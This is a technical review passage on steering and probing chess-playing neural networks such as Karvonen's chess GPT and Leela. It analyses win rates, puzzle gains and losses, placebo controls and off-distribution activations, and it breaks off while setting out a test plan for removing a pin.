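A skill vector isn't meant to help in one particular kind of position, so whole games are a natural test. Karvonen's chess models learned to predict human moves. Beginners and experts often play different moves in the same position, so estimating the players' strength improves the predictions. Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% of the time on a copy with random weights, so the trained model represents skill much more clearly than an untrained one.

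The skill vector is the average activation in strong players' games minus the average in weak players' games. Both averages cover turns 25 to 35, when the players' skill is more evident than in the opening. Karvonen adds the vector at every character from the first move on. He reports that it is effective at all stages of the game, but doesn't give separate results for each stage.

Subtracting the two averages removes what strong and weak players' games have in common, but it doesn't remove differences other than skill. If strong players choose different openings or still have more pieces on the board at turn 30, the vector may include those differences too.

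Karvonen also built a skill vector from the probe's weights. On boards with a random start, the best win rate with this vector was 42.2% for the larger model and 24.7% for the smaller one. With the vector made from averages, the rates were 43.2% and 31.3%, so the source of the vector mattered more in the smaller model.

### Results against Stockfish

The models played Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half from boards on which a program had already made 20 random moves. Karvonen ran 5,000 games for each result in the table:

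| Model | Start | Win rate without an edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

A draw counts as half a win. The model's input is limited to 1,023 characters, so Karvonen stopped games after 90 turns and gave the win to whichever side was more than a pawn ahead in Stockfish's evaluation. He also limited Stockfish by positions searched instead of by time. This may be why the unedited 16-layer model wins 69.6% of its games here, compared with 64% in his earlier test.

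Karvonen limited the strength of the edit by requiring at least 98% of the model's moves to remain legal. When the vector was too large, the model produced illegal moves and random characters, as it did when Karvonen used too strong an edit to delete pieces. The rule excludes this breakdown, but an edit could still make illegal moves ten times as common, because the unedited 16-layer model makes them only 0.2% of the time. If the model makes 40 moves in a game and errors are independent, an error rate of 0.2% produces at least one illegal move in about 8% of games, and a rate of 2% does so in about 55%. Karvonen doesn't give the legal move rate for each skill edit, so the size of any increase is unknown.

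### Could the small gain be chance?

The improvement from 69.6% to 72.3% is small enough that luck needs to be considered. If each game is an independent win or non-win, the standard error of a win rate p over n games is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.696 × 0.304 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0065

The unedited win rate therefore has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points, and the edited rate has one of about 0.63. The standard error of the difference between them is:

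√(0.65² + 0.63²) ≈ 0.91

A gain of 2.7 points is about three of these standard errors. If the edit had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about three times in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.9 to 4.5 points, so the improvement could be barely worthwhile.

Draws make the true standard error slightly smaller, because a draw's score of one half is often closer to the average than a win or a loss. If a fraction d of games are draws, the variance per game is p(1 − p) − d/4. With 10% draws, the standard error of the unedited rate would be 0.61 points instead of 0.65.

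A bigger problem is that Karvonen tried several strengths and groups of layers, reported the best result for each type of edit, and did not describe confirming it on new games. If he had played 5,000 games with each of ten settings that had no effect, the best of the ten would still have beaten the model's true win rate by about one percentage point on average. The actual number of settings is unknown, but this selection probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is. Sandmann and colleagues avoid the problem when they steer Leela by choosing the strength on some puzzles and measuring the effect on others.

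Selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the gains are large relative to their standard errors. The 8-layer model's gain of 5.2 points from the normal start is about five standard errors of the difference, and the 16-layer model's gain of 26.5 points after random moves is about 30.

### Why the gain is larger after random moves

Karvonen attributes the difference to the models' training, which taught them to predict the next move in a human game, not to find the best one. Twenty random moves look like very weak play, so a model trained on human games should expect more weak moves to follow, even if it could predict better ones. When he applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random starts, it classified 99.4% as low-skill. Adding the skill vector counteracts this estimate, so the model predicts moves that stronger players would make.

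In a normal game, there is less for the vector to correct. The average rating in the training games was 1,690, and under the standard Elo formula, a score of 69.6% against an opponent rated 1300 corresponds to a rating of about 1,440:

1300 + 400 · log₁₀(0.696 / 0.304) ≈ 1,444

The model is therefore already predicting the moves of players who are better than it is. Raising its estimate of their skill can't help it find moves beyond its ability. Karvonen likewise suggests that the larger model improves more after random moves because it has more unused ability for the vector to bring out.

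Results with the sign reversed fit this account. In games from the normal starting position, subtracting the vector lowers the 16-layer model's win rate to 11.9%, close to the 16.7% that the unedited model gets after random opening moves. But a low win rate could also mean that the edit has damaged the model's play in general. The two edits are not exact opposites either, because Karvonen subtracted the vector at nearly every layer but added it only at later ones. Comparing the model's moves with those of weak human players would help show whether it was playing like them or just playing badly.

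The skill estimate also can't account for all of the loss after random moves. Karvonen notes in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that the vector restores only about half of it. For the 16-layer model, the calculation is:

(43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7) ≈ 50%

For the 8-layer model, the figure is 46%. He leaves open whether the models fall short of their full ability because they struggle with unfamiliar positions or because the edit is too crude to recover it. Random moves can also leave one side with a decisive advantage before the model makes its first move, so even a model that played as well as it does in normal games might not win 69.6% of these games. These percentages may therefore understate how much of the model's ability the vector restored.

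### How a win rate can hide side effects

An overall win rate is an average over many kinds of position. If the skill vector raised the win rate by 10 points in half of all games and lowered it by 4.6 points in the other half, the overall gain would still be 2.7 points. The effect already differs widely between normal and random starts. In a test with equal numbers of each, the 16-layer model's average gain would have been 14.6 points, which would not match its gain from either kind of start.

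The published win rates only loosely limit how many wins the edit could have turned into losses. Each game with the edit can be imagined as having a matching game without it, with the same starting position and the same randomness in Stockfish's play. Ignoring draws, the gain from the normal start could then mean that 2.7% of games changed from losses to wins and none changed the other way. It could also mean that as many as 30.4% changed from losses to wins and 27.7% from wins to losses. After random moves, the edited 16-layer model could in principle have lost every game that the unedited model won. Such extremes are very unlikely, but the win rates alone can't rule them out.

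An edit might also improve the model's attacks and weaken its endgames, and the game's result would reflect only the combined effect. Because Karvonen stops each game after 90 turns, mistakes that the model would have made later don't count. Stockfish at level 0 misses many chances, so it may fail to exploit a new weakness that a stronger player could.

Researchers could learn more by grouping starting positions by type, such as open middlegames or rook endings, and playing the same ones with and without the edit. When the win rate is near 50%, a change of 10 percentage points reaches three standard errors with about 450 games in each condition. Karvonen's 5,000 games per setting would therefore have been enough to test about eleven position types separately. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many games. Having a strong engine grade every move would reduce the number of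 games needed, because each game would provide dozens of measurements instead of one result.

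## When steering corrects some of Leela's mistakes, which correct moves does it lose?

Steering Leela away from cautious play corrects about four puzzles for every one it spoils. When Sandmann and colleagues tested this edit on 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The published steering results for AlphaZero and for Karvonen's chess models don't include such a count. Sandmann and colleagues report only the total number of lost puzzles, so we have to partly infer what kind of correct move the edit loses.

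### Reading moves from the middle layers

Leela normally chooses its move from the activations after the last of its 15 layers. To find out which move it favours earlier on, Sandmann and colleagues adapt a technique called the logit lens. Each layer of Leela computes:

h′ = Norm(k · h + attention(h))

next h = Norm(k · h′ + MLP(h′))

Norm is the rescaling that follows each addition, and k is a fixed number. To read the move at layer 8, they set the attention and MLP terms of all later layers to zero and keep the rescaling. They then pass the vectors for all 64 squares to the part of the network that scores moves, which gives the move Leela would play if the later layers added nothing.

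Layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last. Policies read in this way get stronger with depth. In a tournament between them, the policy from layer 0 had a rating of 609, the one from layer 10 had 1082, and the one from layer 13 had 1670, while the full network reached 2268.

A forgotten puzzle is one whose solution is the top move at a middle layer but not in the final output. In one example, Leela can capture on f1 with its queen, giving check and forcing mate on the next move. The capture has a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the final output, where a quiet queen move to c8 ranks higher. The value output is also wrong before the capture, giving Leela a 1.4% chance of winning, but rises to 99.8% after it.

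Of the 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The researchers also collected a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to exclude easy ones. In this set, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3%.

Some of the early solutions may be correct by luck. Captures dominate the readings from the first few layers, and the queen capture on f1 already ranks first at layer 0, with 46%. A puzzle that starts with a capture could therefore count as forgotten even if no layer had computed why the capture wins.

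### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

To test for this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move further than 95% of patches to a random square did. Look-ahead was present by this standard in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use for patching.

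The attention entry in L12H12 that links the third move's target square to the first move's target square also still matters. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, zeroing this entry has a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the f1 example, zeroing it cuts the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

These results show that information about the future move still supports the correct move, but not that a middle layer needed it to find the solution. A further experiment tested this by reading Leela's move at layer 13 after zeroing the entry. It used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at that layer. Zeroing the entry removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for the other 4,095 entries. Also zeroing the corresponding entry in a second head, L13H3, raised the share to 44.4%.

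In more than half of these puzzles, the correct move remained the top choice without either entry. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because the same information could reach the first move's square by other routes. Some solutions may instead rest on simpler heuristics, such as favoring captures and checks.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, Leela still has the right answer after the last layer's attention step, so the wrong one must come from the MLP step that follows.

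### Steering with the gradient of a concept

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that the late layers override solutions because they favour safe play. To measure this, they use concept scores from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation consists of hand-written terms for king safety, threats, mobility and so on. For each legal move m, they calculate how much the move changes a concept's score, Δc(m), then average over all moves using Leela's probabilities π(m):

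C = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

Suppose Leela gives 70% probability to a quiet move that improves the score by 40 and 30% to a sacrifice that worsens it by 60. Then C is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10, so a move drawn from the policy improves the score by 10 on average.

The steering vector comes from the gradient of C, which shows how C would respond to small changes in the activations. The calculation starts from the moves' scores before softmax, z(m):

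∂C/∂z(m) = π(m) · (Δc(m) − C)

This is 0.7 × (40 − 10) = 21 for the quiet move and 0.3 × (−60 − 10) = −21 for the sacrifice. To increase C, the network would have to score the quiet move higher and the sacrifice lower. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating gradients in a neural network, then finds which change in the activations at a chosen layer would have this effect.

The researchers average these gradients over 10,000 positions from computer games and over all 64 squares. This gives a single vector of 768 numbers, which they add to every square. They again set the steering strength α relative to the average length of the activations. They don't use any puzzles to calculate the vector.

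For all concepts, a higher score is better for the player to move. A higher score for "opponent threats" therefore means that the opponent threatens less. A negative α makes Leela put less weight on reducing those threats, so it takes more risks.

Because the vector is the same in every position, it also pushes Leela towards risk when the only good move is a careful defence.

### Puzzles gained and lost

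Sandmann and colleagues tried strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 at every layer. A puzzle counted as solved only if Leela found all of the player's moves in the principal variation or gave checkmate. The best setting was opponent threats at layer 13 with a strength of −0.5. They also report a setting at layer 2 that did nearly as well with a different concept, the vulnerability of the opponent's king:

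| Edit | Solve rate | Puzzles gained | Puzzles lost | Share of previously solved puzzles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | – | – | – |
| Opponent threats, layer 13 | 92.5% | 519 | 129 | 1.5% |
| Opponent king vulnerability, layer 2 | 92.1% | about 540 | 186 | 2.1% |

The gain of about 540 follows from the solve rates and the 186 losses. The last column divides the losses by the roughly 8,856 puzzles that Leela solved without steering:

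129 / 8,856 ≈ 1.5%

As with Karvonen's win rates, the solve rate alone would hide these regressions. A net gain of 390 puzzles could mean that Leela still solved every puzzle it had solved before, or that it failed 754 of them (8.5%) and solved all 1,144 it had previously failed.

Edits with similar solve rates can lose different numbers of correct moves. The layer 2 edit's solve rate is only 0.4 percentage points lower than the layer 13 edit's, but it spoils 44% more of the puzzles Leela had solved. It also appears to correct slightly more mistakes, so it changes Leela's answers more often in both directions. If the losses from the two edits were independent, the difference of 57 puzzles would be about three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The edits differ in more than one of layer, concept and strength, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

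In the 240 forgotten puzzles that the layer 2 edit recovered, the edit mainly weakens the final override rather than producing better solutions in the layers that follow. Sandmann and colleagues found that through the middle layers, the correct move's probability stayed close to what it was without steering, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer.

This explanation applies to fewer than half of the 540 puzzles that the layer 2 edit gained. No layer of the unsteered network had solved the roughly 300 others, so the final layer had no earlier solution to override.

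The layer 13 edit recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among the 10,000, and it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. With 519 gains in total, these percentages imply about 280 recovered puzzles and 240 newly solved ones. Steering therefore seems to make Leela more likely to play forcing moves in general, which helps whether or not an earlier layer had found the solution.

### Is the improvement a result of choosing the best setting?

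To avoid inflating the result by choosing the setting and testing it on the same puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues randomly split the 10,000 puzzles in half, chose the steering strength on one half and measured the solve rate on the other. Over 200 splits, steering against opponent threats at layer 13 averaged 92.43%, compared with 92.46% on all the puzzles. When they also chose the concept and layer on the first half, the average was 92.31%, and they chose opponent threats at layer 13 in 180 of the 200 splits.

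The edit also beat a baseline of 50 random vectors whose strengths were chosen in the same way. The counts of gained and lost puzzles come from one fixed setting chosen on all 10,000 puzzles, but the solve rates agree closely, which suggests that this choice had little effect on the counts.

The researchers also applied the same setting to the separate set of forgotten puzzles, after removing 53 that also appeared among the 10,000. They recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595, compared with 62.4% among the original puzzles. The rate may be higher because sacrifices are more common in the separate set. The filters also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, which makes the solution easier to complete.

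The 71.7% doesn't measure side effects, because Leela fails every puzzle in this set without steering, so an edit can only gain puzzles there. The researchers also collected 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves without steering, where an edit could only lose puzzles, but they report no steering results for them. At a loss rate of 1.5%, Leela would fail about 350 of these puzzles after the edit.

### Which solutions are at risk?

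Sandmann and colleagues conclude from the 129 regressions that reduced caution doesn't help in every puzzle. They don't say how many of the lost solutions were quiet moves, defensive moves or sacrifices, or whether the replacement moves were serious blunders.

Quiet and defensive solutions are the most likely losses, because the edit favours moves that do less to counter the opponent's threats. About 74% of the puzzles that Leela solved don't involve a sacrifice. If all 129 losses came from this group of roughly 6,550, the loss rate there would be 2.0%. The rate would be higher if the losses came mostly from the smaller group of puzzles that require a defensive move.

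Steering could also make Leela miss a sacrifice it would otherwise find. If a position offers two tempting captures and only one wins, a push towards risk may favour the wrong one. Leela has to find every move of the solution, so it could also play the sacrifice correctly and then miss the quiet move that should follow.

The concept vector might partly push Leela towards particular types of move. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so favouring those moves would raise the solve rate even if Leela's representation of threats played no part. Across 31 concepts, steering worked somewhat better with those that more reliably identified such moves, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles at layer 13.

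But move types don't explain the whole effect. Steering against opponent threats worked better than its link to move types predicts, and the gap was larger than for any other concept. Steering with own king safety, which should also reflect caution, worked only slightly better than predicted. It helped only in the last layers, where its best solve rate was 90.9%.

The puzzles Leela stopped solving after the edit could help settle this. If its replacement moves were mostly captures and checks that accomplish nothing, the edit would seem to have created a crude preference for forcing moves. If they were mostly attacking moves that ignore a real threat, that would better fit the edit's intended effect on caution.

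### Ordinary positions and whole games

A loss rate of 1.5% on puzzles may understate the damage in ordinary play. Lichess puzzles come from real games, but only from moments when one line is clearly best, and that line is often a sacrifice or a series of checks. Caution is correct more often in a normal game. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they explain why less caution helps on puzzles.

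The balance also depends on how often Leela is wrong to begin with. On the 10,000 puzzles, steering corrected 45% of Leela's failures (519 of 1,144) and spoiled 1.5% of its successes. If those rates held elsewhere, gains and losses would be equal at an error rate w for which:

0.454w = 0.0146(1 − w)

The solution is w ≈ 3.1%. Where Leela's error rate is below this, steering would spoil more correct moves than it fixes mistakes, even if it spoiled correct moves no more often than it does in puzzles. Leela's error rate on the puzzles was 11.4%.

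In ordinary positions, the edit would probably correct a smaller share of mistakes, because fewer of them come from missing a sacrifice. It would probably also spoil more good moves. On the same 10,000 puzzles, halving the gains and doubling the losses would be enough to almost cancel the improvement, with 260 puzzles gained and 258 lost.

Sandmann and colleagues report no full games played by the steered network. Their Elo ratings were measured for policies read from each layer without steering, so we can't tell from them whether steering makes Leela stronger or weaker.

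The ratings are a reason to be careful about steering. The final layer overrides many correct puzzle solutions, but it also raises the tournament rating by about 600 points, from 1670 to 2268, so it helps more than it hurts over a whole game. The final layer does much more than make Leela cautious, though, so the rating doesn't show how much of this benefit steering would remove.

The same tournament could test this directly. Each pair of policies played 400 games, two from each of 200 openings with the colours swapped. In a match of this size between the steered and unsteered networks, the standard error of the score would be at most 2.5 percentage points, so a difference of about 50 Elo points would be three standard errors. A strong engine could also grade Leela's moves in the 10,000 positions used to calculate the vector.

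### Does search repair the mistakes?

With enough search, Leela finds nearly all of the solutions that its policy alone forgets. How much search it needs depends on the policy, because the engine repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result found so far after the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the total visits to all moves in the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a number that grows slowly as the search continues. For a move the engine hasn't tried yet, the second term is c · P · √N.

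A low P therefore delays the discovery of a winning move. In the f1 example, the capture's probability falls from 31% at layer 13 to 5.8% in the final output, a factor of about 5.3. If c stays the same, the engine needs about 28 times as many visits (5.3²) for the second term to reach the same size. The real delay is shorter because the engine evens out the probabilities somewhat before it searches.

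Sandmann and colleagues measured the delay by running the engine with the normal policy and with the policy read from layer 13. Neither version was steered, and both used the full network's value output. A node is roughly one position that the search evaluates, and here a puzzle counts as solved if the engine plays the first move correctly:

| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles, final layer | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 | Solved puzzles, final layer | Solved puzzles, layer 13 |
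|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

Without search, the final layer makes Leela miss 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles it would otherwise get right, but Leela needs that layer to get 23.3% of the solved ones right. With 8 nodes, the layer still lowers accuracy on the forgotten puzzles by 21.6 percentage points, but raises it on the solved ones by only 1.4. The final layer therefore helps most when there is no search, and the harm that remains with search is that Leela takes longer to find sacrifices.

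The table can't show which policy is better overall. The researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final layer solves them, so the final layer scores 0% on one set and 100% on the other by definition. Almost any other policy would score higher on the first set and lower on the second. The table also omits puzzles that no layer solves.

The search that Leela's policy learns to imitate also favours the correct move in forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran this search, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to that move. If these positions had occurred in training, Leela would have learned to favour it, so the override is more likely a habit that works in most training positions but fails in these.

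Steering might improve the engine less than the puzzle results suggest, because at 2,048 nodes the unsteered engine already finds 99.1% of the forgotten solutions. Search would probably also repair many of the regressions. But steering at layer 13 could make the value output, which the search relies on, less accurate. We can't test for this side effect with the layer 13 readout, because the readout leaves the value output unchanged.

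## How can an effect of the edited concept be told from general disturbance?

An edit along a "pin" or "king safety" direction can change a network's output even if the network wasn't using that concept. The edit may have changed a related concept, or disturbed the network in a way that would change almost any output. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines this problem in the 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays without search, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. An edit along the pin direction changed the network's evaluations, but an edit along a direction for a different concept changed them more.

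### Pins in a searchless chess network

In an absolute pin, a piece stands between its own king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen. The piece can't leave the line, because that would expose the king to check. For example, if White has a king on e1 and a knight on e4, and Black has a rook on e8 with nothing else on the e-file, the knight has no legal moves.

A linear probe trained to detect pins from the network's activations did much better than three baselines. The first, a probe on the raw piece positions, shows how much a linear probe can read from the input alone. The second, a probe on an untrained copy of the network, shows how much comes from the random mixing of that input. The third, a probe trained on random labels, shows how well a probe can appear to do when there is nothing to learn.

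They then edited the activations along the pin direction with a mean difference, the method behind Karvonen's skill vector. In its basic form, the edit is:

x′ = x + α(μ_pin − μ_no pin)

The two μ terms are the average activations in positions with and without a pin.

The network evaluates one legal move at a time. It divides the possible results into buckets, from a certain loss to a certain win, and gives each a probability. The engine plays the move with the best expected result. The edit often changed which bucket was most likely but rarely changed the recommended move.

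These two results are compatible. Suppose each bucket covers one percentage point and three moves have winning chances of 61.5%, 55.5% and 40.5%. An edit that lowers all three by 3 points puts every move in a new bucket, but the first move is still the best. Counting bucket changes therefore exaggerates the edit's effect on play.

An edit may have worked even if few moves change, because adding or removing a real pin often leaves the best move unchanged. The engine also scores only moves that are legal on the real board. If an edit removed the pin on White's knight, the knight's moves should become playable, but they would not appear in the output unless the researchers scored them separately.

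### The placebo direction

The direction with the larger effect represents a broader concept, the alignment of a king with a rook, bishop or queen. Every absolute pin requires this alignment, but the alignment can also occur without a pin. If White also has a bishop on e2, the king and the black rook are still on the same line, but the knight can move because the bishop shields the king.

The alignment direction, which the researchers call a placebo, had a larger effect than the pin direction at the same magnitude. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the pin edit barely moved the activations along the alignment direction at that layer, and overlap between the two probably doesn't explain the pin edit's effect. But the size of that effect is poor evidence that the network uses pins, because the value output may be sensitive to many directions related to kings and open lines. Better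 evidence would be a change in the moves that depend on the pin, with little change in the others.

Comparing edits of equal length is also not always fair. Suppose positions with and without a pin differ by an average of 3 units along the pin direction, while positions with and without an alignment differ by an average of 1 unit along the alignment direction. An edit of length 3 would then equal the average difference for pins but be three times the average difference for alignments. A fairer test would compare the two directions at equal lengths and again at equal multiples of their average differences.

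The choice of layer could also favour one direction. In both the 270M network and a 9M version, the probe was most accurate at one layer and the edit had its largest effect at another, as Davis and colleagues found in their chess network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that early layers of a 270M chess transformer encode concepts such as centre control with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in deeper layers. If two concepts peak at different layers, comparing them at a single layer could give the wrong ranking.

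Controls can also change what a part of a network appears to do. Two blog posts describe an attention head in Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human play. The first, *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, switched off parts of the network and linked the head to knight forks, moves where a knight attacks two pieces at once. The follow-up, *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, used constructed positions and found that the head mainly suppresses pointless, quiet knight moves. Either function would make forks stand out from other knight moves, so comparing forks with ordinary positions was not enough to distinguish the two functions.

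### No edit and random vectors

Scoring the unedited network on the target board shows how much of an edit's score comes from the overlap between the original and target boards. The autoencoder edits in Davis and colleagues' network scored about the same as no edit, which showed that they had failed. But this comparison can't show how a successful edit works. An edit that only made the network avoid moving from c2 would also do well in Karvonen's test, even if the network still represented a pawn there. Moves onto or through c2 are better evidence that the network no longer represents the pawn.

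A random vector of equal length tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect. The probe edits of Davis and colleagues and the concept edits of Sandmann and colleagues both passed this test. However, it's an easy test to pass if the network mostly uses a small part of its activation space. Suppose 50 of 1,024 dimensions matter for the output. A random vector then typically has only this fraction of its length in those dimensions:

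√(50 / 1,024) ≈ 0.22

A concept vector that lies entirely within the 50 dimensions would push the relevant activations 4.5 times as hard.

Researchers could make a stricter control by shuffling the "pin" and "no pin" labels before calculating the mean difference, then scaling the result to the original length. This vector reflects how real positions differ, so it should have more of its length in dimensions that the network uses. Distinguishing the effect of a pin from that of an alignment would still require the placebo direction.

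### The network's own output on the target board

The most informative reference is the network's output on a real input that has the target board. An edit that only changes the intended part of the board should produce nearly the same output. Researchers could score the match like this:

Match = 1 − D(edited, reference) / D(original, reference)

D is the distance between two sets of move probabilities, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences. A match of 1 means the edited output equals the reference, and 0 means the edit brought it no closer. Suppose the probabilities of three moves are:

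| Run | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original board, no edit | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Target board, no edit (reference) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1 |
| Original board, edit X | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Original board, edit Y | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.2 |

Edit Y mostly raises a move that the network wouldn't choose on the target board. Researchers who recorded only the original favourite would miss this, because both edits lower that move to 30%. The score resembles Brodjian and colleagues' Edit Fidelity, but it uses the network's own output as the reference instead of the correct answer, so the network's ordinary mistakes don't count against the edit.

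Researchers can give Leela the altered position directly, but they also need to account for its history. Poupart and colleagues describe the standard input as 112 planes of 8×8 squares, with 104 planes encoding up to eight positions. If researchers remove a rook only from the current position, the earlier positions still contain it, as though it had vanished between moves. The simplest solution is to use Jenner and colleagues' version of Leela, which takes only the current board. Researchers could also put the altered position in all eight places, since Monroe and colleagues repeat the earliest position when part of the history is missing. The edited run would need the same kind of history. Otherwise, the comparison would also measure the effect of removing the original history.

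The two boards may also have different legal moves. Leela's policy covers 1,858 possible moves, and the software removes the illegal ones before calculating probabilities. Researchers should apply the target board's list of legal moves to both runs. Otherwise, a move that is legal only on the target board could never appear in the edited output.

A concept vector has no single target board. For example, moving the black rook to d8 ends the pin on e4, and so does moving a white bishop from f1 to e2, but each change has other consequences. It would therefore be better to use several boards as references and look for the changes they have in common.

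Othello-GPT takes a list of moves (passes are not recorded) instead of a board, so the reference has to be another legal game that reaches the target board with the same player to move. Each move adds one disc and discs never leave the board, so a target with one flipped disc must come from the same moves in a different order. Ten moves have about 3.6 million possible orders, many of them illegal, so a program could search through them early in a game, but this quickly becomes impractical as the game continues.

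Boards with an erased disc usually have no reference. They have n + 3 discs, which normally means it's the other player's turn, so no legal game can reach them unless a player has passed. Every board in Li and colleagues' unreachable set also lacks a reference. For both kinds of board, researchers can still compare the output with the legal moves, but not with what the network would naturally predict.

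A network may not make exactly the same predictions after two real games that reach the same board. For example, if rows are lettered, columns are numbered and White starts on D5 and E4, the openings C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 lead to the same position. The difference between the predictions after such pairs shows how closely researchers can expect a perfect edit to match a real game.

### Activations outside the normal range

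An edit can also produce activations unlike those from any real input. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, steered activations in a language model almost surely match no real prompt exactly. The result covers steering with random vectors and with differences between average activations. But an exact match is a very strict test, because text inputs produce only isolated points in activation space and an edit that misses one by a tiny amount fails. The mismatch matters for side effects only if it changes how the later layers respond.

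Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common editing methods, including mean-difference edits, do push activations outside their natural distribution. They show why this can mislead with a small artificial network that has three units and classifies an input as A if any unit is active. Real A inputs activate the first or second unit, and real B inputs activate none. The mean difference between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to one of the B inputs gives:

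(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)

Adding the vector to one B input activates only the third unit, which no real input activates. The network answers A, as intended, but the result doesn't show how it normally recognises A. Adding the same vector to the other B input activates the first unit, which some real A inputs also activate. The same vector can therefore work through the network's normal mechanism on one input but not on another.

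Grant and colleagues also show that an edit may appear harmless in one context and change the output in another, which is a reason to test an edited chess network on positions very different from those used to build the vector. Whether an unnatural activation is a problem depends on the claim being made. An unusual mechanism may be acceptable if the goal is only to make Leela solve more puzzles, but it would undermine the claim that Leela's normal mistakes come from the steered concept.

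A simple check is to compare the size and direction of edited activations with the natural variation between inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for edits to the language model Gemma 3. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, but the 5th percentile for pairs of unedited activations was 0.997, so cosine similarity may not be sensitive enough to detect a harmful change. Comparing the effects of edits at different tokens is more useful. Edits at a neighbouring token moved the activations about as far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so distance alone didn't explain the result.

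An edit's distance from natural activations can fail to show whether it worked through the normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on after an edit. Switching them off showed which successful edits depended on them. Two common distance measures were then tested on identifying the same edits, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a task with gendered pronouns and at most 0.62 on a second task. Edits that worked through a hidden pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that worked normally.

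Liu and Chen instead examine the layers after the edit. They record the normal range of each unit in real runs that give the same answer, then repeat the edited run with every unit limited to its range. If much of the network's preference for the answer disappears, the edit depended on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when hidden pathways pushed individual units out of range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

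In the unmodified language models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits failed this test in any model and task. That is encouraging for activation patching and mean-difference edits, but the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases that involved only unusual combinations. Edits optimised for a particular answer call for more caution, because 81–100% of the successful ones on the pronoun task relied mostly on hidden pathways that pushed units out of range, when such pathways were available during optimisation. Li and colleagues' gradient edit optimises a probe's reading instead of the final answer, so this result may not apply to it.

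To use the test on Leela, researchers would have to extend it to attention and to all 64 squares, because Liu and Chen limit only the MLP units at the last token.

Making edits weaker, or having them follow the curve formed by natural activations, may reduce general disturbance. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger edits make outputs less valid by moving activations further from their natural region, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the same idea as a hypothesis. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested curved edits on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found that they gave more natural outputs than straight-line edits. Curved edits might suit gradual concepts such as player skill better than the three possible states of an Othello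 square.

### A test plan for removing a pin

The pin direction in the 270M network would be a good subject for a complete test. Suppose researchers subtract it from the activations in this position with Black to move:

- White has a king on e1, a bishop on f1, a knight on e4 and a pawn on d3.
- Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8 and pawns on d7 and f7.

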